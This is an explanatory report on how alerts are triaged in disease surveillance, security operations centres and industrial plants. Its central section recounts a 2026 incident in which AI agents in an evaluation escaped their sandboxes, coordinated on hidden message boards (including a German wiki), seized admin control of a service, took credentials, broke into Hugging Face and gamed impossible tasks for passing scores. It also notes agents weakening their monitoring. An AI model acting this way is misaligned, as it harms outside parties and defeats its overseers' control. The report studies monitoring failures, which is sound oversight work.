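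The paper's abstract describes this as a gain over alert-based methods, but the reviewers had already abandoned alerts, so the gain is over browsing charts by hand. The group had also used a ranked list alone for 30 weeks, and the full system was about five times faster than that. The ranking may therefore account for a factor of roughly ten, and the better screens for the rest. Some of the gain probably came from reducing clerical work, since one reviewer recalled spending a good deal of time scrolling, sorting and documenting under the earlier arrangements.

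Events per minute also doesn't measure how many outbreaks the reviewers caught. A recorded event could be a reporting error or a real rise in illness, and no one knows how many events the reviewers missed. A reviewer who became less selective about what to record would also look faster. There are some signs that quality held up. The reviewers corrected none of their records during the evaluation, but at least three during the trial of the bare list. They also noted wider patterns, such as repeated spikes of respiratory illness in several counties of Puerto Rico, and a later check found that these patterns matched notable public health events.

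Two of the reviewers belonged to the core team that designed the system, and there was no control group. A gain this large probably reflects a real improvement, but another agency shouldn't expect the same number.

The group never considered letting the software work alone, partly because of liability and partly because people know things that aren't in the data. Joshi and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which hospitalizations rise sharply. The software may flag an outbreak, while a reviewer knows that a new policy has changed how hospitals record admissions. The reviewer can dismiss the alert that day, but the model will keep comparing new figures with the old baseline and might need several days to adapt by itself. At Delphi, a methodologist works with the engineers and reviewers on changes to the method, typically once a month.

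### What security analysts mean by a false positive

Companies monitor their computer networks in a similar way. A *security operations centre* collects alerts from many detection tools, and its analysts decide which to close and which to escalate.

Escalation failed at the American retailer Target in 2013, when intruders stole customers' credit card data. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) recount in *99% False Positives* that a new $1.6 million detection system found the malware. Target's centre in Bangalore picked up the alert and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off because false alarms had made them worry that the software might disrupt the business. Most centres avoid automatic responses for the same reason.

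Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres, most of them British. The title of their paper comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". Analysts sometimes used "false positive" to mean that a tool had reported a security event that hadn't happened. More often they meant a *benign trigger*, where the rule worked as written but the activity was legitimate. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will raise many alerts at a company that knowingly runs old software.

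Neither kind of alert comes from an attack, so both count as false alarms when precision is calculated. But the 99% is one person's estimate, and it mostly describes benign triggers rather than faulty tools. One practitioner in the survey gave a matching figure of 1 real threat per 100 alerts investigated, but another reported 50 in 200. The double meaning may also help explain why analysts in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) didn't regard false positives as a major problem.

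When a badly written rule causes an alert, someone has to rewrite the rule, whereas a benign trigger usually means that the system's world model lacks a fact about the organisation. One centre misinterpreted a customer's network going quiet every Friday, not knowing that the customer's staff worked a different week. Another investigated a large amount of strange traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told the analysts about.

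Adding an exception for every such case is risky. One customer sells a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale sets off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that intruders use to delete data. The analysts can't switch the rule off, since a real attack could contain the same words. *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that exceptions also accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception for old Java could still be in force years after the company has upgraded, when an old copy would be suspicious.

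In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 employees of a working security operations centre to judge real alarms from that centre and explain their decisions. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. A team that revises its rules using the reasons analysts record could therefore make the wrong change even when the analysts closed the right alerts.

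### Do analysts ignore two thirds of their alerts?

Articles about alert fatigue often repeat that security teams receive 4,484 alerts a day and ignore 67% of them. The figures come from a 2023 report by Vectra, which sells threat detection software. According to IBM's *Alert fatigue reduction with AI agents*, they are based on a survey of 2,000 security analysts at firms with at least 1,000 employees. They are therefore analysts' estimates rather than counts from alert queues.

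An average of 4,484 alerts a day may not describe a typical firm. If nine firms receive 1,000 alerts a day and a tenth receives 36,000, the average is 4,500. In Alahmadi and colleagues' small survey, 45% of respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day and some received more than 100,000. People in different jobs may also count different things. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* quotes a FireEye poll in which 37% of security executives at large enterprises reported more than 10,000 alerts a month. The other 63% presumably received no more than that, which is about 330 a day.

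The meaning of "ignored" is just as uncertain. An analyst might use the word for an alert that nobody opened, for one of 50 duplicates, or for a benign trigger that takes two seconds to recognise, and only some of these are dangerous.

Even a perfect count of ignored alerts wouldn't show how many attacks the analysts missed. The survey's figures imply about 3,000 ignored alerts a day. If 1 alert in 10,000 came from a real attack, as in the centre mentioned earlier, and analysts ignored alerts at random, they would ignore a real one about every three days. The count could be the same if they ignored only alerts they had correctly recognised as harmless, and they would then miss no real ones.

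Surveying analysts can't show how many attacks they miss, because they can't report an attack they never noticed. In the Vectra survey, 71% thought their organisation might have been compromised without their knowledge, which measures how worried they were. IBM also quotes a survey, cited by Deloitte, in which 47% of attacks over 12 months were missed because of poor visibility or context. At best, respondents could count only the missed attacks that someone discovered later. A Vectra vice president told Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* that the results of a follow-up survey had changed little, but repeating the same kind of question has the same weakness. Staging attacks, or having other analysts re-examine a random sample of ignored alerts, would give better estimates.

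### Judging the AI's verdict

Vendors and researchers propose AI to relieve this workload, but they have seldom tested it in working centres. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies. Only nine had evidence from real centres, and 55 described systems that screen alerts without using human feedback during operation. Only one study, by some of the survey's authors, tested a system in more than one environment.

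The survey also found very few negative results, but *CT0* (2026) reports one. Its AI model ranked 47,064 groups of alerts, and the researchers checked what share of the attack-related groups fell in roughly the top quarter. The AI's ranking put 6.0% of them there, compared with 42.4% for a simple ranking by count. A random ranking would have put about 25% there, so the AI did considerably worse than chance. Delphi's success with ranking evidently depended on having suitable scores.

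Many centres first used language models as general assistants. In a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which Ndichu and colleagues summarize, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. They mostly wanted help understanding commands and writing text, and they made the decisions themselves.

Newer systems investigate the alert and propose a verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the researchers built during 14 months of fieldwork at a university's security centre, where two of them worked as analysts. The AI searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device's owner and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. An analyst then edits the report and files it. Six experienced analysts voluntarily used the system on the 108 alerts in the study.

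At first the analysts hardly used the AI software, because checking its text meant repeating its searches. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts had used it on three alerts in the four weeks before this change, and they used it on 105 in the following two months. They reused at least part of the AI's text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. The paper gives counts showing where the analysts and the AI disagreed.

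| AI's verdict | Alerts | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |

Many of the changes in the middle row came from local knowledge. Fifteen of the 26 alerts that analysts downgraded to benign concerned the same kind of encrypted tunnel. Such a tunnel would look odd in most offices, but the analysts knew it was common on a network full of students' own devices, information the AI lacked.

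The top row, where analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, is harder to interpret. They may have accepted them because all were right, or because a tidy report with screenshots gave them no reason to look further. Screenshots can show that evidence is genuine, but not that the AI searched in the right places. Banstola and colleagues didn't have anyone re-investigate the alerts independently, so we can't tell whether the analysts showed good judgement or automation bias.

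In 26 reports the analyst also deleted the AI's statement that it was uncertain. The analyst may have known enough to justify this, but anyone who later uses those reports to revise a detection rule will see a firmer conclusion than the AI's investigation supported.

The most frequent users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per alert, although this figure relies on analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work took. Analysts now mostly decide whether to accept a finished report. They usually kept nearly all of the draft or wrote their own from scratch.

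### Alerts that no person sees

An AI that closes alerts by itself removes even that check. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models would do this. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack, and gave AI agents 1,247 of the alerts it produced, 225 of them caused by the attack. The agents could search the logs before deciding whether to dismiss or escalate each alert.

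The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, and the agents wrongly dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. They often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong, even though they might have run the wrong search. Having an agent review its own decision made the results worse. With one method, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into errors. The agents also searched no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although a person will look at an escalated alert and may never see a dismissed one.

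Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system in which one AI agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third judges between them and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

This is a large improvement, but the test was rather easy. Two detection rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms. The agents didn't know this, but their success on this sample is still weak evidence that they would catch quieter attacks. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying the other agents' mistakes on the same alerts. However, an agent that misses 40% of the alerts from an attack could still expose it, since one escalated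 alert might be enough.

Some systems learn when to close an alert by imitating analysts' past actions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one called AACT, which closes benign alerts automatically and escalates critical ones, and lists it among systems that reduced workload with few misses. If tired analysts have been dismissing a certain kind of real attack, a system trained on their decisions could learn to dismiss it too, and no one would then review those alerts and correct the record.

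Random checks of closed alerts find few attacks for the hours they take, as with the AI filter described earlier. A centre can at least keep a full record of what the AI closed and why, so that when an attack is discovered another way, staff can search for earlier alerts about it. Ndichu and colleagues recommend logs that no one can alter, records that investigators can read, and technical limits on what the AI may close. They also recommend using dismissals that analysts have confirmed to update the detection rules, with safeguards to stop attackers from creating blind spots. Without these, an intruder could set off the same harmless alert for weeks, wait for the system to stop raising it, then attack by that route.

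## How AI developers handled alerts about their own agents in 2026

OpenAI also uses AI to decide which alerts a person sees, but its monitors watch AI agents rather than intruders. In March 2026 it described how it monitored the coding agents its staff use. That July, agents taking a test in another part of the company broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had investigated an alert about agents taking the same kind of test and let the test continue.

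### Monitoring the coding agents

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how an alert reaches human reviewers in the March system. Within 30 minutes after a coding session ends, a language model reads the whole record, including the user's messages, the agent's written reasoning and the commands it ran. If the agent's conduct seems to conflict with the user's wishes or the company's rules, the model assigns a category and a severity level. Suspicious cases go to people on the safety oversight and security response teams, who don't see the other sessions.

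Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of these records. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, roughly seven a day, and none of the highest severity in real sessions. Assuming at least 20 million records, no more than about 1 in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. This is a tiny workload compared with a security centre's. But many of the 1,000 alerts came from staff deliberately testing the monitor, and OpenAI did not report what share of the rest were correct.

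The evidence about what the monitor missed is also limited. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but employees can report only what they notice. In a separate test, where an agent tried to sabotage code, the monitor performed perfectly, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real work in several respects. The company acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in ordinary use.

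At least one alert led to a wider change. An agent had tried to get around a restriction, and OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged this. Rewording them made similar incidents less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

The monitor covered more than 99.9% of traffic from internal coding agents, but that percentage excludes agents doing other work. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had concentrated on coding rather than research, which includes training new models and evaluating what they can do. Models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which relays reporting by Reuters. The Hugging Face break-in started in one of those evaluations.

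### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. But agents in many sandboxes could reach the same internal service, which supplied them with software. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on that service, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet.

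OpenAI set out what its staff saw in a technical report that August.

| Date | What staff saw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | None described |
| June 27 | An alert about a program probing machines on the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert after the shared service crashed, then signs that agents had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
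| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the evaluation and, on July 20, found the link to Hugging Face |

The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. The June 27 alert had warned OpenAI two weeks earlier that these evaluations were getting out of control, but it did not indicate that Hugging Face was in danger.

The people who handled that alert identified the right evaluation and discovered that its agents were using the shared service as a message board and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't identify them, give their reasons, or say whether they knew what another team had seen in May. They apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the day before.

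On July 5, responders found that control and repaired the service. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the message board. On July 8, the day after evaluations resumed, the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

The leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know about the first message board or appreciate why communication between agents mattered. Yet the June responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and a different team had seen it in May. Similarly, a letter about low ozone readings reached NASA but may never have reached the satellite team.

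When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert about credentials came three days later. It concerned activity inside OpenAI and at first seemed unrelated. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

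### Overload, misjudgement or unclear authority?

Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that evaluations moved fast and produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents between July 8 and July 13. One person would need 194 hours to read them at ten seconds each.

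But overload doesn't explain the June 27 decision well, because people opened that alert, investigated it and found its source. A heavy workload may still have stopped them from investigating further, but OpenAI hasn't published how many other alerts they were handling.

More likely, the staff misinterpreted the alert. Signs of hacking are normal in a test of hacking, so they may have regarded it as what security analysts call a benign trigger. This is an inference, since OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but it fits an OpenAI employee's comment to TIME, quoted by The Decoder, that models had escaped from sandboxes before "and we always try to patch them". In the July 5 response, staff likewise fixed the software flaw but didn't reconsider what the agents were likely to do next.

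OpenAI's staff handled the case without revising their model of the system. The company's sandboxes were designed for agents that worked separately, and evidence that agents were cooperating should have led staff to question that assumption. Nuclear plant crews in simulators also stuck to a wrong diagnosis. At OpenAI, though, several groups each saw part of the evidence, so the problem may have been more that nobody put the parts together than that one group clung to its explanation.

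It was probably also unclear who had the authority to stop the evaluation. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, in The Next Web, says that on-call staff "decided" it did not need to stop, whereas OpenAI's report says they "advised" this. If they only gave advice, someone else must have been able to overrule it, and OpenAI doesn't say who. In its plan of action, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Companies often promise clearer rules after an accident, whatever caused it, so the promise is only weak evidence that confusion about authority affected the June decision.

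The most plausible account is that staff misjudged what the activity meant and that poor communication between teams kept the mistake from coming to light. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI says, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

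Hindsight makes the June decision look worse. To judge it fairly, we'd need to know how many similar alerts staff had investigated and rightly left alone. But pausing an evaluation is easy to undo. If a pause cost $20,000 and a break-in at another company cost $20 million (invented figures), pausing would be worthwhile whenever it had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the break-in.

OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but it doesn't say whether they examined these decisions. It also arranged for two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to review the agents' behaviour independently. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of the attack. The company's own investigation was outside their remit, and they hadn't seen its report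 before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the reviewers' report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

### Stopping first and investigating afterwards

The August report also says that OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and evaluation, and aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and those responders can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI was also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

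On June 27, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is itself a reason to stop, and responders no longer need to find someone with the authority to make that decision.

The rule could be disruptive if many severe alerts are false. Suppose there are ten severe alerts a day and responders can clear eight in time. The other two will each interrupt an experiment, even if both turn out to be harmless. Researchers may then press for quick dismissals to keep their experiments running. OpenAI's requirement of conclusive evidence should limit this, but the company would need to check dismissed alerts to find out whether it does.

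By October, according to Business Today, the monitoring had several layers. *Activation probes* looked for telltale patterns in a model's internal calculations. Reviewer models then examined its reasoning and tool use. Finally, investigating agents could read the full transcript and decide whether a person needed to review the case.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 99.9% of internal coding-agent traffic | All training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations of frontier models, plus internal use of the Codex coding agent |
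| Alerts | About 1,000 moderate and no top-severity alerts in five months | Not reported |
| Share of alerts that were false | Not reported | Not reported |
| Share of real problems missed | Not measured | Not reported |
| Speed | Review by the AI monitor within 30 minutes of a session's end | In one incident, an alert within 15 minutes and human review three minutes later |

The broader coverage matters most, because the March system would not have read the ExploitGym transcripts. It also couldn't have flagged a session until the session ended, and some of the agents in July worked for days.

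Adding layers can also cause real problems to be missed, as with AI triage in security centres. If a case had to pass all three layers to reach a person, and each layer independently passed on 95% of real problems, only 86% of real problems would reach a person.

In METR's investigation, researchers had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was examining. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes him as calling it "very credulous." An investigating agent with the same weakness might accept a suspect agent's innocent explanation and close the case. OpenAI's agents may be better at this, but OpenAI would have to publish their error rates to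 show it.

### A live incident and a replay

In September a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Business Today, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led staff to discover the break-in.

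The September response was a clear improvement, showing that an alert from a training run could reach a person quickly under working conditions. But the response time covers only the start of the review, and a decision can take longer. On June 27, staff investigated and still let the run continue. A single incident that OpenAI chose to publish also can't show how often the monitoring misses incidents.

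OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded system, which sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In August the company had estimated that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

The replay is a useful minimum test, since the new system should at least catch the incident that prompted it. But OpenAI built these safeguards after its staff knew what the agents had done. While reviewing old training records, the company had also specifically improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in July. Success in the replay is therefore much weaker evidence than success on a new kind of misbehaviour would be.

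The published result also includes no false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every run would pass the same test, and responders would soon stop taking it seriously. OpenAI could replay several weeks of ordinary evaluations alongside the July records and report how many alerts the monitor raised on each.

Counting back a little over 30 hours from the first intrusions at Hugging Face on July 11 gives the night of July 9 or the morning of July 10. Agents had been on the internet since July 8, and others had reached it in May. The replay seems to measure how quickly the system would have caught the last escape before the break-in, rather than whether it would have caught the earlier ones.

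Finally, a replay can't show what a human would have decided, even though thirty hours and two weeks would each have been enough time to stop the agents.

### Who gets paged

In one case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, a monitor kept recording findings but no one received an alert, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

OpenAI's severity levels determine how urgently people hear about a finding. Only the highest level, P0, immediately pages the security team. Severity therefore acts as a second threshold, after the one that determines whether the monitor records a finding. If the system rates a serious problem too low, the finding will be in the log but the security team won't get an immediate page.

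Lowering the second threshold would produce more pages and risk alert fatigue. Keeping it high could mean that responders almost never get a page. No real session reached the highest severity in the five months covered by the March figures, although that scale may not match the one OpenAI used in October. Responders who are rarely paged have little practice, and they can't tell from the silence whether all is well or the notifications have stopped. Operators in the Ohio control room had the same trouble during the 2003 blackout, after their alarm software failed.

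A simple precaution is to send a harmless test alert at regular intervals and require a person to confirm that it arrived. OpenAI's August plan includes automated tests of whether its controls work as intended. In October, OpenAI added plans to require a documented case that the monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that does not meet this requirement.

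### What OpenAI now expects of its agents

OpenAI ran the ExploitGym agents without its usual safeguards because it assumed they would stay in their sandboxes, according to The Decoder. In March, it had reported no evidence that its coding agents had motives beyond their assigned tasks. That may have been accurate for coding sessions, but it was a poor predictor of how agents behaved in July. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group.

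OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI now describes its models as powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are inadequate. Its technical report advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that attackers' attention is as limited as a human's. Its new security design allows for the possibility that any single service or computer is already compromised.

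The company also revised its explanation of why agents misbehave. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, and agents that couldn't find a legitimate solution kept looking for other ways to get a passing score.

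Training had encouraged this persistence. When OpenAI reviewed old records, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that some had been rewarded for results they obtained that way. This evidence had been accumulating in the company's data, but its monitoring had focused on coding agents.

OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to cross a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a list, the June responders would have had to escalate the alert because they had found a message board and a route into the wider network, even if each agent's conduct looked normal for a hacking test. The events of July have strongly influenced the list. OpenAI also plans audits to look for failures that its existing tests wouldn't catch, which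 it will need if the next incident looks different.

### Incidents at other companies, and ones that outsiders found

Anthropic and Meta have reported smaller incidents involving their own agents, according to The Indian Express. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Parts Of An Internal Monitoring System* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases of agents accessing outside systems without authorisation. A count of incidents wouldn't show which developer handles alerts best, because a company with better monitoring may find more of them, and one that publishes more will look worse.

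Companies also don't publish everything they know. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers searching the internet found 15,000 edits on a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had been using as a message board. The activity dated from May, and OpenAI had known about it without disclosing it. Disclosing such incidents was still voluntary in the United States, as Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained to The Indian Express.

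METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would find out which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

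## Who may change the thresholds and the model

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the evaluation behind an alert could continue, and it is still unclear who could have stopped it. Any organisation with a monitor has to assign five powers, including the power to stop a system. At the substation, these are the powers to silence an alert for the evening, change the 12-megawatt threshold, edit or retrain the model to include the heat pumps, restore an earlier version if the edit goes wrong, and switch the monitor off.

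The effects of these powers differ in how far they reach and how easy they are to undo. If an engineer silences one alert for an hour, it comes back by itself. Raising a threshold affects every later alert, and nobody sees the ones it prevents. Editing the model may change the forecasts for hundreds of substations at once. Switching the monitor off is easy to reverse, but the load may go unmonitored until someone does.

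### Refinery alarms after Milford Haven

Industrial plants have detailed rules about silencing alarms and changing thresholds, partly because of an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes how the accident happened. A thunderstorm disturbed several units that morning, and staff tried to keep one of them running when they should have shut it down. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped into a flare system that couldn't handle it. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked out and exploded, roughly five hours after the trouble began.

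The two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or 25 a minute, according to the regulator's full investigation. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an *alarm flood*, a rate too high for an operator to manage.

Fewer alarms would have solved only part of the problem, because the control system had the wrong position for the valve. HSE also criticises the displays for giving no overview of the process. A screen comparing the flow into and out of the vessel might have exposed the mistake. The company had also modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences.

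EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, published *Alarm Systems*, the fourth edition of its guide EEMUA 191, in 2024. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the guide's benchmark is an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The American standard ISA-18.2 has similar figures. In its 2009 edition, according to Siemens' *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* (2014), 150 alarms a day per operating position is very likely to be acceptable and 300 is the most an operator can manage.

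At six minutes per alarm, the review time assumed earlier for security alerts, 300 alarms would take 30 hours a day. The maximum is therefore realistic only if operators spend less than five minutes on the average alarm. Emerson, which sells control systems, acknowledges that validating the published targets requires more research on human performance. Its own example has a target of fewer than 288 alarms a day, almost twice the 150 in ISA-18.2. These figures are useful rules of thumb, but 300 alarms a day is not an exact safety limit.

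A plant can meet any target for alarm rates by raising its thresholds until the alarms stop. ISA-18.2 makes this harder by also setting a target of zero unauthorised suppressions and zero unauthorised changes to alarm settings. Siemens describes how the controls work:

- An operator can *shelve* an alarm, which hides it for a preset time. The system must list all shelved alarms, so that nobody forgets them.
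- Maintenance staff can take an alarm out of service for repairs. They have to document the reason, any interim alarm and the tests required before the original returns.
- Changing an alarm limit requires review and approval first. The system should record the time, the old and new values and who made the change.

Engineers should also compare the running settings with a master database from time to time. If somebody had changed a limit from 10.0 to 99.99, for example, the engineers would see the difference and could restore the approved value. The international standard IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), has clauses on the same controls and on software that changes alarm settings by itself.

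IEC publishes its standards as recommendations and doesn't certify that anyone follows them. But where a major accident is possible, EU law requires a site's safety procedures to cover alarm management and take account of best practice, although it doesn't set a maximum alarm rate (IChemE, 2021).

Compliance with the benchmarks seems patchy. Siemens reported that operators in many control rooms received an average of one alarm a minute, or 1,440 a day, nearly five times the maximum. Siemens sells alarm systems, so it has an interest in reporting this. But Human Factors 101 also describes EEMUA's limits as challenging for many hazardous sites, and quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift. None of this comes from a representative survey, so it can't show what share of plants comply.

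### Approving changes to medical software in advance

A refinery can approve a new alarm limit itself, but in the United States a company that sells medical software generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Getting permission for each change is slow for a model that needs regular retraining. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and can later make the changes it covers without a new application.

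The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells a bedside monitor that warns of episodes of dangerously low blood pressure. Its plan might look like this (the product and figures are invented):

| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms, with the same inputs and purpose |
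| Test | Compare the old and new versions on 10,000 past hospital stays, 500 of them with an episode, from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Acceptance limits | At least 20% fewer false alarms; at least 84% of episodes detected; detection in every age group no more than 5 percentage points below the old version |
| Fallback | Keep the old version if the new one fails any limit; restore it if the new one performs badly after release, and tell the hospitals |

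The new version gives 25% fewer false alarms and detects 430 of the 500 episodes (86%). But among patients over 80, it detects 43 of 60 episodes (72%), compared with 48 (80%) for the old version, so the company records the failure and doesn't release the update.

A difference of five patients could easily be due to chance, so the company may have rejected a good update. It can collect more data on older patients and try again. But it can't relax the limit after seeing the result, because changing the plan would generally require a new FDA review.

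Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsuitable version will pass. If each of ten unsuitable versions has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each.

The fallback helps if an update is worse than the version it replaced, but it is less useful against drift. When the Michigan hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in 2020, its patients had changed, so an earlier version of the model would probably have been out of date too.

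A change control plan lets the manufacturer, but not the hospital, change the model. Nurses can dismiss an alert and the hospital can stop using the monitor, but neither can retrain the model. The FDA can require the plan to include instructions for using the device safely as it changes, and a duty to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended. The manufacturer would need a new review to use the same monitor to predict heart attacks, because that is a different purpose.

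An update that stays within the plan needs no new submission, so the test results normally remain in the manufacturer's quality records, where FDA inspectors can examine them. Outsiders have little evidence about how often updates fail their tests or how closely manufacturers follow their plans.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the five powers between the *provider*, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The duties described here apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The substation's monitor might qualify if the grid company relied on it to prevent dangerous overloads.

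Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

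The engineer on shift could disregard an overload alert or stop the monitor, but she probably couldn't add the heat pumps to its model. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, so the provider should receive the grid company's reports of repeated false alarms.

Before retraining the model, the provider has to decide whether the change is a *substantial modification*, which requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider defined in advance don't count as substantial, so a provider can plan ahead much as it can under the FDA's scheme.

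A grid company that makes a substantial modification to the system takes on the provider's legal duties. This should discourage careless changes, but it may also discourage a company that knows local conditions better than the provider from correcting an obvious error.

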